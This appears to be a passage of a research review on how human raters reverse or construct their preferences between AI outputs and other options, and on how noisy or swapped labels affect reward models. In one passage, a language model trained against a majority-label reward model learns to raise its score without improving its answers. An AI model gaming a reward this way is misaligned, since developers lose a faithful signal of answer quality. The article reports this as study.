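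A more direct test would control what raters have in mind by asking them to judge the same pair once on tone and once on accuracy. Raters who construct their preferences should change their choices to fit the instruction, while those with no preference should keep choosing at random. But the instruction might itself create a preference, so the result would show how raters choose when prompted, not how they chose before.

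Repeats are better suited to finding raters who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart, so that everyone has at least 15 to 20 repeats. With 20 repeated pairs, a rater who answers at random has a 6% chance of reversing six or fewer, compared with 91% for a rater whose true reversal rate is 20%. In the researchers' example, the extra ratings add $250 to a $5,000 project.

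### Harm labels after removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured consistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than across repeats of the same prompt. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

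A low ratio counts as consistent, but prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A person who distinguishes mild child-safety requests from severe ones therefore gets a higher ratio than someone who rates nearly all of them close to 100, even though the first person may be judging more carefully.

Raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive instead of just adding noise. But ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which could explain at least part of the link.

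The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and used the majority view as its label. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

Some labels would change no matter how the researchers divided the raters, because opinion on some prompts is almost evenly split. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, a random group of five will have a majority for "harmful" only 59% of the time. The researchers don't compare their result with random halves, so we can't tell how many of the changes were due to inconsistency. They also say it is still unknown whether filtering raters in this way improves reward models.

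### Choices repeated over several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, planned their repeats in advance, although their participants compared hypothetical patients, not AI outputs. Their main results cover 404 people who decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new random order and the patients randomly placed on the left or right.

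On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This is a different measure from the repeat reversal rate. Someone who does so 20% of the time ($p$ = 0.8) has a repeat reversal rate of 32%, the same as in the AI-memory retest if we count its ties as reversals. At 6%, the repeat reversal rate would be 11%.

The measure also makes people look more consistent than they are, because the researchers counted each person's more frequent answer as their usual one. Someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would seem to depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average, instead of 50%.

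People were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs, when it was close according to a model of their other choices, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is therefore more than random noise. But we would also expect these patterns from random noise in close pairs, as in the Bradley-Terry and drift-diffusion models.

Their better evidence for a real change in preferences comes from comparing sessions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models made the same predictions. Agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions increased, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a person's priorities changed, because someone with fixed priorities who answers erratically would also produce a different model each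 time. But if constant noise were the only cause, we wouldn't expect the disagreement to grow with time.

Reversals within a session could also be compared with reversals between sessions, since each pair appeared twice per session. A higher rate between sessions would suggest that preferences had drifted in the days between. The researchers' consistency score combines both kinds of reversal.

Some participants relied on fewer details about the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired, in which case developers might prefer the earlier choices, or that they had worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later choices would be better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons.

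### Changes of mind after using an answer

A changed rating may be an improvement if the person has since acted on the answer and learned whether it was good. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension built to study this. It prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation on five-point scales, then to rate it again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel.

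Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the conversations were about homework.

| What people rated | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

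On every measure, people became less favourable more often than they became more favourable. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and that p-value was not corrected for testing several measures. The pattern may also come from very few people. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which is about what the test gives when four people all move in the same direction. If the test had treated the 29 changes as independent, the p-value would have been far lower.

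The interviews are better evidence that people learned something. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another discussed a school project, then consulted several papers and raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy. In cases like these, the second judgement is better informed, so a developer who averaged both judgements would keep part of the mistake.

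We can't tell how many of the revisions reflect learning. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the person acted on the chatbot's answer, and the study had no comparison group that rated conversations again without a related event. The repeated surveys may also have affected people's judgements, since one participant said the surveys had made them more aware of the chatbot's tendency to flatter. And because people rated one conversation at a time, a drop in trust doesn't show that they would now have preferred a different answer.

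### The same pair with a different question

A second judgement can also differ because the question has changed. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people judge the similarity of 90 pairs of AI responses in two rounds. They rated overall similarity from 1 to 5 in the first round, then rated similarity of meaning and form separately in the second.

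One pair scored 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. These scores are compatible because two responses can make similar points in very different ways. Across all pairs, the overall ratings correlated more strongly with meaning (0.71 after accounting for form) than with form (0.33 after accounting for meaning). Qiu and colleagues averaged the ratings of three people per pair, so these correlations don't measure how consistent any one person was.

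"Which response is better?" also combines several questions, so a rater can reverse their choice just by weighting accuracy and tone differently the second time. Researchers could check for this by asking the overall question and separate questions about accuracy and tone both times. If the separate ratings stayed the same while the overall choice changed, the rater probably changed the weights rather than misread a response.

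### Consistent people who disagree

A simple formula connects how often people contradict themselves with how often they disagree with each other. Suppose each person has their own probability $p$ of choosing A, with an average of $m$ across people, and all choices are independent. Then

$$\text{disagreement between two people} = 2m(1-m)$$

$$\text{average repeat reversal rate} = 2m(1-m) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

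where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ across people. The two rates are equal if everyone has the same $p$, and the gap between them widens as people's usual choices differ more.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that people's reasons for preferring an AI output are stable but differ from person to person. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated how much qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy had mattered to their choice. The researchers randomly divided each person's conversations into two halves and compared the ratings across the halves. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the quality. Correlations this high occur only when each person's ratings are similar in both halves and differ from other people's.

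A low correlation wouldn't necessarily mean that people's preferences were unstable. The same researchers estimated how much each person rewarded particular features of a response, such as length. The estimates from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. But the correlation was no higher than 0.044 even in simulations where people had stable differences of a realistic size. A typical participant had only six conversations, which was too few to measure their individual tastes.

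Agreement without stability requires something that changes many people's minds in the same direction. Independent noise can't produce it, because under the formula people never contradict themselves more often than they disagree with each other. Suppose ten colleagues compare two AI answers about a workplace policy, and nine prefer the one that describes the policy as still in force. The company then announces that it has repealed the policy, and a week later nine prefer the other answer. On each occasion, 80% of the pairs of colleagues agree, but at least eight of the ten people have reversed their choice.

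## Experiments that change the presentation or swap the choice

Experimenters can induce a reversal by changing the task, which repeat tests leave unchanged, or by changing the record of the choice. The oldest examples come from studies of gambling.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets with roughly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

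The students said which imaginary bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. If choices and prices reflect the same preference, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
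| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

People's choices conflicted with the prices they gave 45.6% of the time. In nearly all of these cases, they chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for these reversals. The students chose each bet about equally often but priced the riskier one higher 88% of the time. If the prices showed what they really preferred, their choices must have been almost random, which doesn't fit how they described them. On a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average. When they chose the safer bet, the average was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they didn't, so these reversals were not a sign of a weak preference.

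In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Their choices and prices still conflicted 37% of the time. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic concerns a student who chose the safer bet all three times, priced it at 400 points all three times, and priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. The student favored the same bet every time within each format, so repeating either test would have shown a stable preference, even though the two formats gave opposite results.

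Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, so a large prize keeps the price high. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The difference between the possible losses was closely related to which bet people chose (a correlation of 0.82) but not to their prices. The ratio of the prizes correlated with the prices (0.55) but not with the choices (−0.03).

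The economists Grether and Plott described the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Preference reversals persisted despite their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). Repetition and feedback in markets can reduce reversals, but Cox and Grether still saw them in the first round of an auction in *The preference reversal phenomenon*.

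### Options judged together or apart

People see both bets when they choose but only one when they set a price, so the number of bets they see could matter more than whether they are choosing or pricing. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments that varied these factors independently. In these experiments, people preferred riskier bets when they judged each bet on its own and safer bets when they judged them together, whether they were choosing or pricing.

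Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, explains such reversals by how easy each attribute is to judge on its own. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. On Hsee's account, people should therefore give more weight to the cover when they see one dictionary, and to the number of entries when they can compare the two.

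The effect can even make people value a larger set less than a smaller one. In Hsee (1998), people who each saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, they preferred the larger one.

Ratings of AI outputs could show the same pattern. Suppose one answer about a wine stain gives six good tips, and another gives the same six plus two more good ones and one that is pointless but harmless. A rater who sees only the longer answer may mark it down for the pointless tip. A rater who sees both can tell that the longer answer contains everything in the shorter one. Both raters could be sure of their judgments, and might repeat them if asked again in the same format.

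### Ratings and rankings of AI responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study with AI outputs, found that ratings and comparisons often gave different results. It used responses from Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated language model. Some online workers rated 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Others saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better one or "equal". The study combined three workers' answers in each format, then compared the higher-rated response in each pair with the workers' choice.

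| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the formats disagree about 60% of the time. But most of these disagreements involve a tie, which is a weaker conflict than preferring A in one format and B in the other. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 34% of the time.

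These results also do not show that anyone contradicted themselves, because 13 of the 26 workers gave ratings and the other 13 made comparisons. Differences between people are therefore mixed up with differences between formats.

The researchers roughly checked how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. They compared the majority view of three workers who had ranked a pair with the view of a fourth, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. The table above, scored the same way, gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and rankings. Switching formats therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching to another worker within one format. Format could still have an effect, because the comparison between formats uses two groups of three, which should agree more often than a group of three and one person. But we can't attribute most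 of the 60% to format.

In a third task, workers saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. The results differed from those of the separate ratings for 58% of pairs, although the scale was the same. This could be a joint-separate reversal, but it could also be ordinary noise, since there was no second round of separate ratings for comparison.

Pairs for which the formats gave different winners had closer ratings than pairs for which they gave the same winner. In the gambling experiments, by contrast, reversals were at least as common among strong preferences. The result for AI outputs is consistent with the explanation that when two outputs are rated almost equally, the format or the choice of workers can easily change which one wins.

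Format also affected how much better one system looked than another. Bansal and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on ratings and one on rankings, to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 553 prompts. When people compared the picks with a reference system's responses, the ranking-based picks gained 11.2 percentage points over unselected responses and the rating-based picks gained 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the ranking-based picks gained 4.3 points and the rating-based picks gained 5. The 5.9-point difference under comparison is about two standard errors, and the 0.7-point difference under rating could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the format changes which reward model looks better.

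A later study had the same people use both formats, though they judged paintings instead of AI outputs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 experts on Chinese painting and gave each of them 50 paintings from one category. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and also compared 612 pairs on each quality. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and measured agreement between experts on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

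Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of judgements. The equal numbers matter because a ranking built from hundreds of comparisons should be less noisy than one built from a single score per painting. The result is evidence that people agree more with one another when they compare, but it doesn't show how often an expert scored one painting higher and then preferred the other. A study could measure this by using the same annotators in both formats. Bansal and colleagues' study did not do so, although Zhao and colleagues say it did.

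To measure induced reversals directly, researchers could have the same people rate and compare the same AI responses on different days. They could also repeat one of the formats as a baseline. If people reversed 20% of their choices when they repeated the comparison and 35% when they switched to ratings, the extra 15 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of format.

### Answers that appear all at once

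The way an answer is presented can change how people judge it. Broukhim and colleagues changed text into speech, which alters how people take in the words. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a smaller change by displaying the same written answer either gradually or almost all at once.

Their data come from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models side by side, and can vote for one or call them equal. The site created a natural experiment by accident:

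1. From March 2026, the site stored recent answers to opening prompts to save money.
2. If a visitor typed a prompt that one of the models had recently answered, the site drew a random number.
3. Depending on the draw, the visitor either watched the model write a new answer or received a stored answer from the same model.
4. The developers meant stored answers to unfold like new ones, but a fault cut the delays short. Half of them finished within 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of prompts.

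Because the kind of answer each visitor saw was chosen at random, differences between visitors or prompts are unlikely to explain a difference in votes. The researchers checked the randomization and found that, for the same model and prompt, the kind of answer shown was unrelated to the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site and the other characteristics they measured.

Across 1,005 votes that picked a winner, stored answers were 25.8 percentage points less likely to win than other answers to the same prompt (standard error 4.4). When a stored answer faced a new one, it won 22% of the votes that picked a winner.

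Differences in wording don't explain the result. Among the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms, the same text won on average 57% of those votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. In the Bradley-Terry model, that difference is equivalent to lowering the text's score by about 1.2 points.

Voters could also attach descriptions to their votes, and they explained their votes by the content even though only the presentation differed. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

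There are at least two possible reasons. Visitors may think an answer took more effort if they watch the model write it. Or they may read text more closely when it appears gradually and skim a block that arrives all at once. If they skim, they may still be judging fairly the part they took in. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations.

Part of the penalty also seems to come from the contrast between the two answers. Chen and colleagues looked at how often visitors gave individual answers a thumbs-up. The rate was 5.6% when both answers were new, 3.0 percentage points lower for a stored answer beside a new one, but only 1.4 points lower when both were stored.

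The size of the effect may differ in other settings. Many of the prompts were short questions that visitors asked in identical words, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the ten most common prompts account for 62% of the answers in the experiment. Delivery might matter less in a paid rating project, where people are told to read both answers in full.

Different visitors judged the two versions of each text, so the researchers did not observe anyone reversing a preference. Because the votes are pooled, the drop from 57% to 29% could have happened because some visitors have firm preferences that depend on delivery, or because every visitor became less likely to choose the text. To tell which, researchers would have to show the same people both versions more than once.

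### Swapped choices

In choice blindness experiments, the researcher keeps the options the same but changes the record of what the person chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. They asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made.

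Wu's own experiment swapped people's choices between AI outputs. Each of the 50 participants, recruited online, judged 20 pairs of short responses from a public dataset that developers use to train reward models. They had to explain ten of their choices, but for four of those ten they were shown the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The explanation page had no A or B label and did not show the other response.

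Wu sorted the explanations for all 200 swaps, including the 9% that participants reported, by which response they described.

| What the explanation did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Was too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

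The third row has the clearest cases of people adopting a response they had rejected. One participant was asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

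Such cases made up only 23% of the 182 unreported swaps. In another 38%, people gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they probably remembered something about it and may hardly have read the one they were shown. That looks more like a stable preference than a changed one. These shares are approximate because AI models did the initial sorting, and a second review of the third category reclassified 13 explanations.

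Eleven people made the 18 reports, and the other 39 reported none of their four swaps. The 95% interval for the share of swaps that went unreported is 86% to 94%, but it assumes the 200 swaps are independent, so it is probably too narrow.

### Why people miss a swap

People can have reasons to accept a response they didn't choose, even if they had a real preference and would make the same choice again.

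Some participants may have noticed a mismatch but trusted the page, which told them what they had selected, and assumed that they had clicked the wrong button. They could report a problem only by mentioning it in their explanation. After the task, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not reported any of them. Some of the nine may have realized only while answering the final questionnaire, but others may have noticed earlier and not said so. Wu also cites research on pupil size that suggests some people detect a swap without reporting it.

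Poor memory is another possible explanation for the missed swaps. Participants read 40 unfamiliar responses, and some pairs may have been hard to tell apart because Wu required only that the two texts differ by slightly more than a tenth of their length. A person can reliably prefer one answer for a good reason, then forget its wording a minute later and fail to notice a swap.

Both problems are worse because participants couldn't see the two responses side by side. If they had, they could have compared them again and noticed that the wrong one was marked as their choice. Wu acknowledges that professional rating platforms often keep both responses on screen, so their raters might catch more swaps.

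Wu argues that it doesn't matter if people notice a swap but don't say so, because a platform that collects only labels gets the same corrupted data either way. That is a fair point about a platform that asks raters to check their past labels, since a rater who approves a wrong label leaves the mistake in place. But ordinary platforms don't swap anyone's choices. Wu's participants had already made their choices before the swap, so the 91% doesn't measure how many of those original labels were wrong. For the reward-model experiments, Wu deliberately flipped labels in an existing dataset instead of using these swaps.

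Researchers could test stability better by showing each pair again later, with the responses side by side, and asking for a new choice. If people who missed a swap still picked their original response as often as they did for pairs without a swap, the missed swap would reflect their memory or trust rather than their preference. Researchers could also ask people how confident they are before the swap, to find out whether they miss more swaps when they are unsure of their choice.

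### Preferences after a swap

A swap may also change what people prefer afterwards. Wu cites a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices. Wu also cites a 2013 study by Hall and colleagues in which experimenters secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to a political survey, and the participants' voting intentions shifted.

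These results fit Slovic's account of constructed preferences. Someone who has just explained why a face is attractive has reasons to choose it, even if they gave those reasons for a choice they never made. On this account, the swap would have created a new preference, so choosing the swapped face later would not show that the original preference was weak.

Wu takes the earlier studies as evidence that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, and argues that the same mechanism operates when people label AI outputs. But Wu's participants never chose between the same responses again, so the experiment doesn't show whether any preferences changed. The effect might also be smaller for AI outputs, since 38% of participants' explanations for unreported swaps still described the original choice.

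To find out, researchers would need more than a second choice after each swap, because people also reverse some choices when nobody interferes. They could divide the pairs into three groups:

| What happens after the first choice | What a later reversal could reflect |
|---|---|
| The rater explains the response they chose | Ordinary instability |
| The rater explains the rejected response, knowing that they rejected it | Instability, or the effect of arguing for that response |
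| The rater explains the rejected response, believing that they chose it | Both of these, or the effect of the false belief |

If raters reversed equally often in the second and third groups, but less often in the first, arguing for a response would be enough to change the preference, and the deception would have no additional effect. With 200 pairs in each group and a reversal rate of about 30% in the first, the study could reliably detect an increase of about 13 percentage points. In practice, it would need more than 200 pairs per group, because each rater would judge several pairs.

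## What unstable preferences do to reward models

Most preference datasets record one choice per pair, so a choice a rater would make only 80% of the time looks the same as one they would always make. The harm to a reward model depends more on whether the errors cancel out than on how many labels are wrong.

### Storing an uncertain choice as a certain one

Suppose a rater prefers A to B 80% of the time, and let $d$ be A's score minus B's. If a developer stores one choice of A as a hard label, the Bradley-Terry penalty is $-\ln\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This penalty keeps falling as $d$ grows, so training on this pair alone would push the scores apart forever. A soft label of 0.8 changes the penalty to

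$$-0.8\ln\sigma(d) - 0.2\ln(1-\sigma(d))$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.8$, which reaches zero at $d = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. Above that value, training reduces the gap between the scores.

| Score difference | Push from the hard label | Push from the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 |

Hard labels give the same result as soft labels if there are enough of them. If a pair has 80 labels for A and 20 for B, the average penalty is exactly the penalty for a soft label of 80% for A. Labels on similar pairs can partly replace repeated labels on the same pair, because a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. The risk from hard labels is greatest when each pair has only one label and the model can memorise individual pairs.

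Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained two versions of each reward model on four datasets with several votes per pair. One version learned from the share of votes for each response, the other from the majority choice alone. Majority labels produced larger score differences, but not consistently better predictions. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on the MultiPref dataset, majority labels raised accuracy on one benchmark from 71.7% to 75.9% and lowered it on another from 59.3% to 57.1%. On the second benchmark, they also raised the mean squared error of the model's probabilities from 0.236 to 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

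The researchers then trained a language model against each reward model. With the majority-label reward model, the quality of the answers soon fell, as the language model learned to raise its score without improving them. The researchers measured quality with a separate reward model, so this is not direct evidence about what people would have preferred.

Soft labels still can't distinguish a close pair from an erratic rater, because both appear as a smaller score difference. Fang and colleagues add two rough labels for each response, showing whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. A response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, while one that clears them 69% and 31% of the time has the same mean but a spread of 2. Adding these labels improved accuracy on the first benchmark to between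 78% and 82%. However, the labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may come from those models' earlier training.

### What happened when Wu swapped the labels

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by training two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on 160,800 pairs from a public dataset. Before training, Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu then tested both models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

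Swapping an estimated 16.3% of labels halved the smaller model's average margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's), while halving the larger model's took an estimated 32.6%. Accuracy changed much less. The table shows the smaller model's loss of accuracy beside the score difference that a perfectly fitted model would give our 80% pair.

| Labels swapped | Ideal score difference for an 80% pair | Accuracy lost by the smaller model |
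|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Swapping labels brings them closer to an even split, but A stays ahead until half are swapped. Accuracy measures only which response is ahead, so it can miss most of the change. In this calculation, the reward difference halves when 22% of labels are swapped for the 80% pair, and by 25% for any pair. The larger model withstood a higher share of swaps than that, and Wu suggests that its size helped.

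A smaller margin isn't always harmful. If every score difference halved, the reward model would still rank all responses in the same order. When developers use the scores for reinforcement learning, they usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, and they could compensate for the smaller differences by halving that penalty.

More seriously, swapping labels changed which responses the models preferred. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% went from wrong to right. The models also relied more on length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when Wu swapped 30% of labels.

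Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu judged all the picks with the clean model, which favours that model's own choices. The clean model's picks improved on a random response by 0.335 points, but the improvement was practically zero for the model trained with 50% of labels swapped. The corrupted models still gave their picks higher scores when they had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

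Wu swapped either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest, and the choice mattered a great deal. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the clear pairs changed it on 23%. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns. This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces an even larger correction.

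### Why random swaps are only a stand-in

Human reversals differ from Wu's random swaps in at least three ways. They are more common when the two responses are close in quality, they can depend on the order or format of the responses, and some correct mistakes. Random swaps are made regardless of content, so they are as likely to affect an obvious choice as a difficult one.

The targeted swaps don't reproduce human instability either, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Raters with no preference in close pairs would choose each response about half the time, and their labels would mostly cancel out. Reversing every label instead teaches the model the opposite preference. This is more like a consistent bias, such as a page layout that always favours the worse response, than like indecision.

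We also can't treat the reversal rate on repeated comparisons as the rate of swapped labels. If raters choose their usual favourite 80% of the time, they reverse on 32% of repeats, but only 20% of their labels go against their usual choice. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for that 20%, which determines the size of the score difference.

Wu's swaps added to errors already in the data. Researchers agreed with the dataset's original annotators about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this a baseline error rate of 10–15%. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate and never differed in taste, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%.

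Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made the chance of a swap depend on the pair. If the rater's true preference favours the recorded choice with probability $p$, and something flips the label with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing that label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

The method estimates $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label is flipped, from features such as response length while it trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A pair with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has no influence on training, and above 0.5 the method treats the label as reversed. With 40% of labels flipped, a small model trained this way was 70.8% accurate, compared with 54.1% for the best alternative.

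But a program simulated the flips using length as one of its features, so the correction could detect a pattern that had been put there. Xu and colleagues also assume that a rater forms a true preference before anything corrupts it, which doesn't fit people who construct their preference while comparing.

### Weights, extra raters, repeats and ties

A developer who knows that a rater reversed could soften the label or reduce its weight in training, but the two have different effects on what the model learns. Suppose raters choose A 80% of the time in many similar pairs, so they repeat 68% of their choices when asked again, and the developer stores every choice as a soft label of 0.68. Four in five labels favour A at 0.68 and the rest favour B at 0.68. The model learns a 61% preference for A instead of 80%, because the split between the labels already reflects the raters' uncertainty and softening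 each label counts it again. If the developer instead kept the original labels and reduced their weight equally, the balance would stay at 80%.

How much weight a label should get after a late reversal depends on why the rater switched. In the earlier two-look model, between half and all of the switches were right, depending on how the rater used the second look, so the right weight could be anywhere from zero to full. To estimate it, developers could repeat some trials that had reversals and some that didn't a few days later, then compare how often raters made the same choice in each group.

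Other signs of strong preference have had mixed success. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trained reward models to give larger score differences to comparisons that seemed more decisive. On a benchmark outside the training data, agreement among four annotators improved accuracy by 3.0 points. Annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.414). Response time did not help, perhaps because annotators were also answering other questions. A reversal log also describes one person's behaviour, so it may perform more like these two weaker signals than like agreement.

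Developers could instead use reversals to decide where to collect more labels. Broukhim and colleagues propose a similar rule that assigns two human raters if an AI scores the responses far apart, and three otherwise. When the gap between the AI's scores was widest, a single human rating matched the full panel's choice on 76–78% of prompts, compared with 49–52% when it was narrowest. They estimate that the rule would save about a third of the annotation cost on the prompts it covers.

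A second label from a new rater is at least as useful for estimating the average preference as a repeat label from the first rater. If each person always gives the same answer but people disagree, the repeat adds no information. Developers need repeat labels only to find out whether labels vary because each person's preferences are unstable or because people differ.

A tie button lets raters avoid making an arbitrary choice. A developer can treat a tie as a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to include ties as a third outcome, but lacks human-labelled data to test it on. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of AI-generated video, warns that a standard threshold for calling two outputs equal is hard to set.

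### Using response time to estimate an average preference

Estimates of people's average preference based on choices alone can be wrong when some people care much more than others. Echenique and colleagues address this with the drift-diffusion model, in which people answer faster when their preference is stronger. In May 2026, they presented a method that needs only one choice and one response time from each anonymous rater.

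Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer A, with a drift rate of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift rate of −2. The average drift rate is −0.25, which favours B. But with decision boundaries at 1 and −1, raters choose A about 52% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks A higher. Response times contain information about preference strength that the choices lack, because the second group answers about twice as fast (0.48 time units on average, against 0.92).

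The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary from how rare very fast answers are.
2. Convert each response time into a weight. With boundaries at 1 and −1, an answer after 0.25 time units gets a weight of 3.0, one after 0.5 gets 1.0, and one after 1 gets 0.16.
3. Count choices of A as positive and choices of B as negative, multiply each by its weight, and take the average.

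With enough raters, the result approaches the true average drift. In simulations, its error kept shrinking with more data, while Bradley-Terry's error levelled off.

They also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, to estimate how much people cared on average about the amount and the delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimated direction of these preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993–0.994 for Bradley-Terry. That is an error of roughly 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. The improvement is small, and the task is much simpler than comparing AI outputs.

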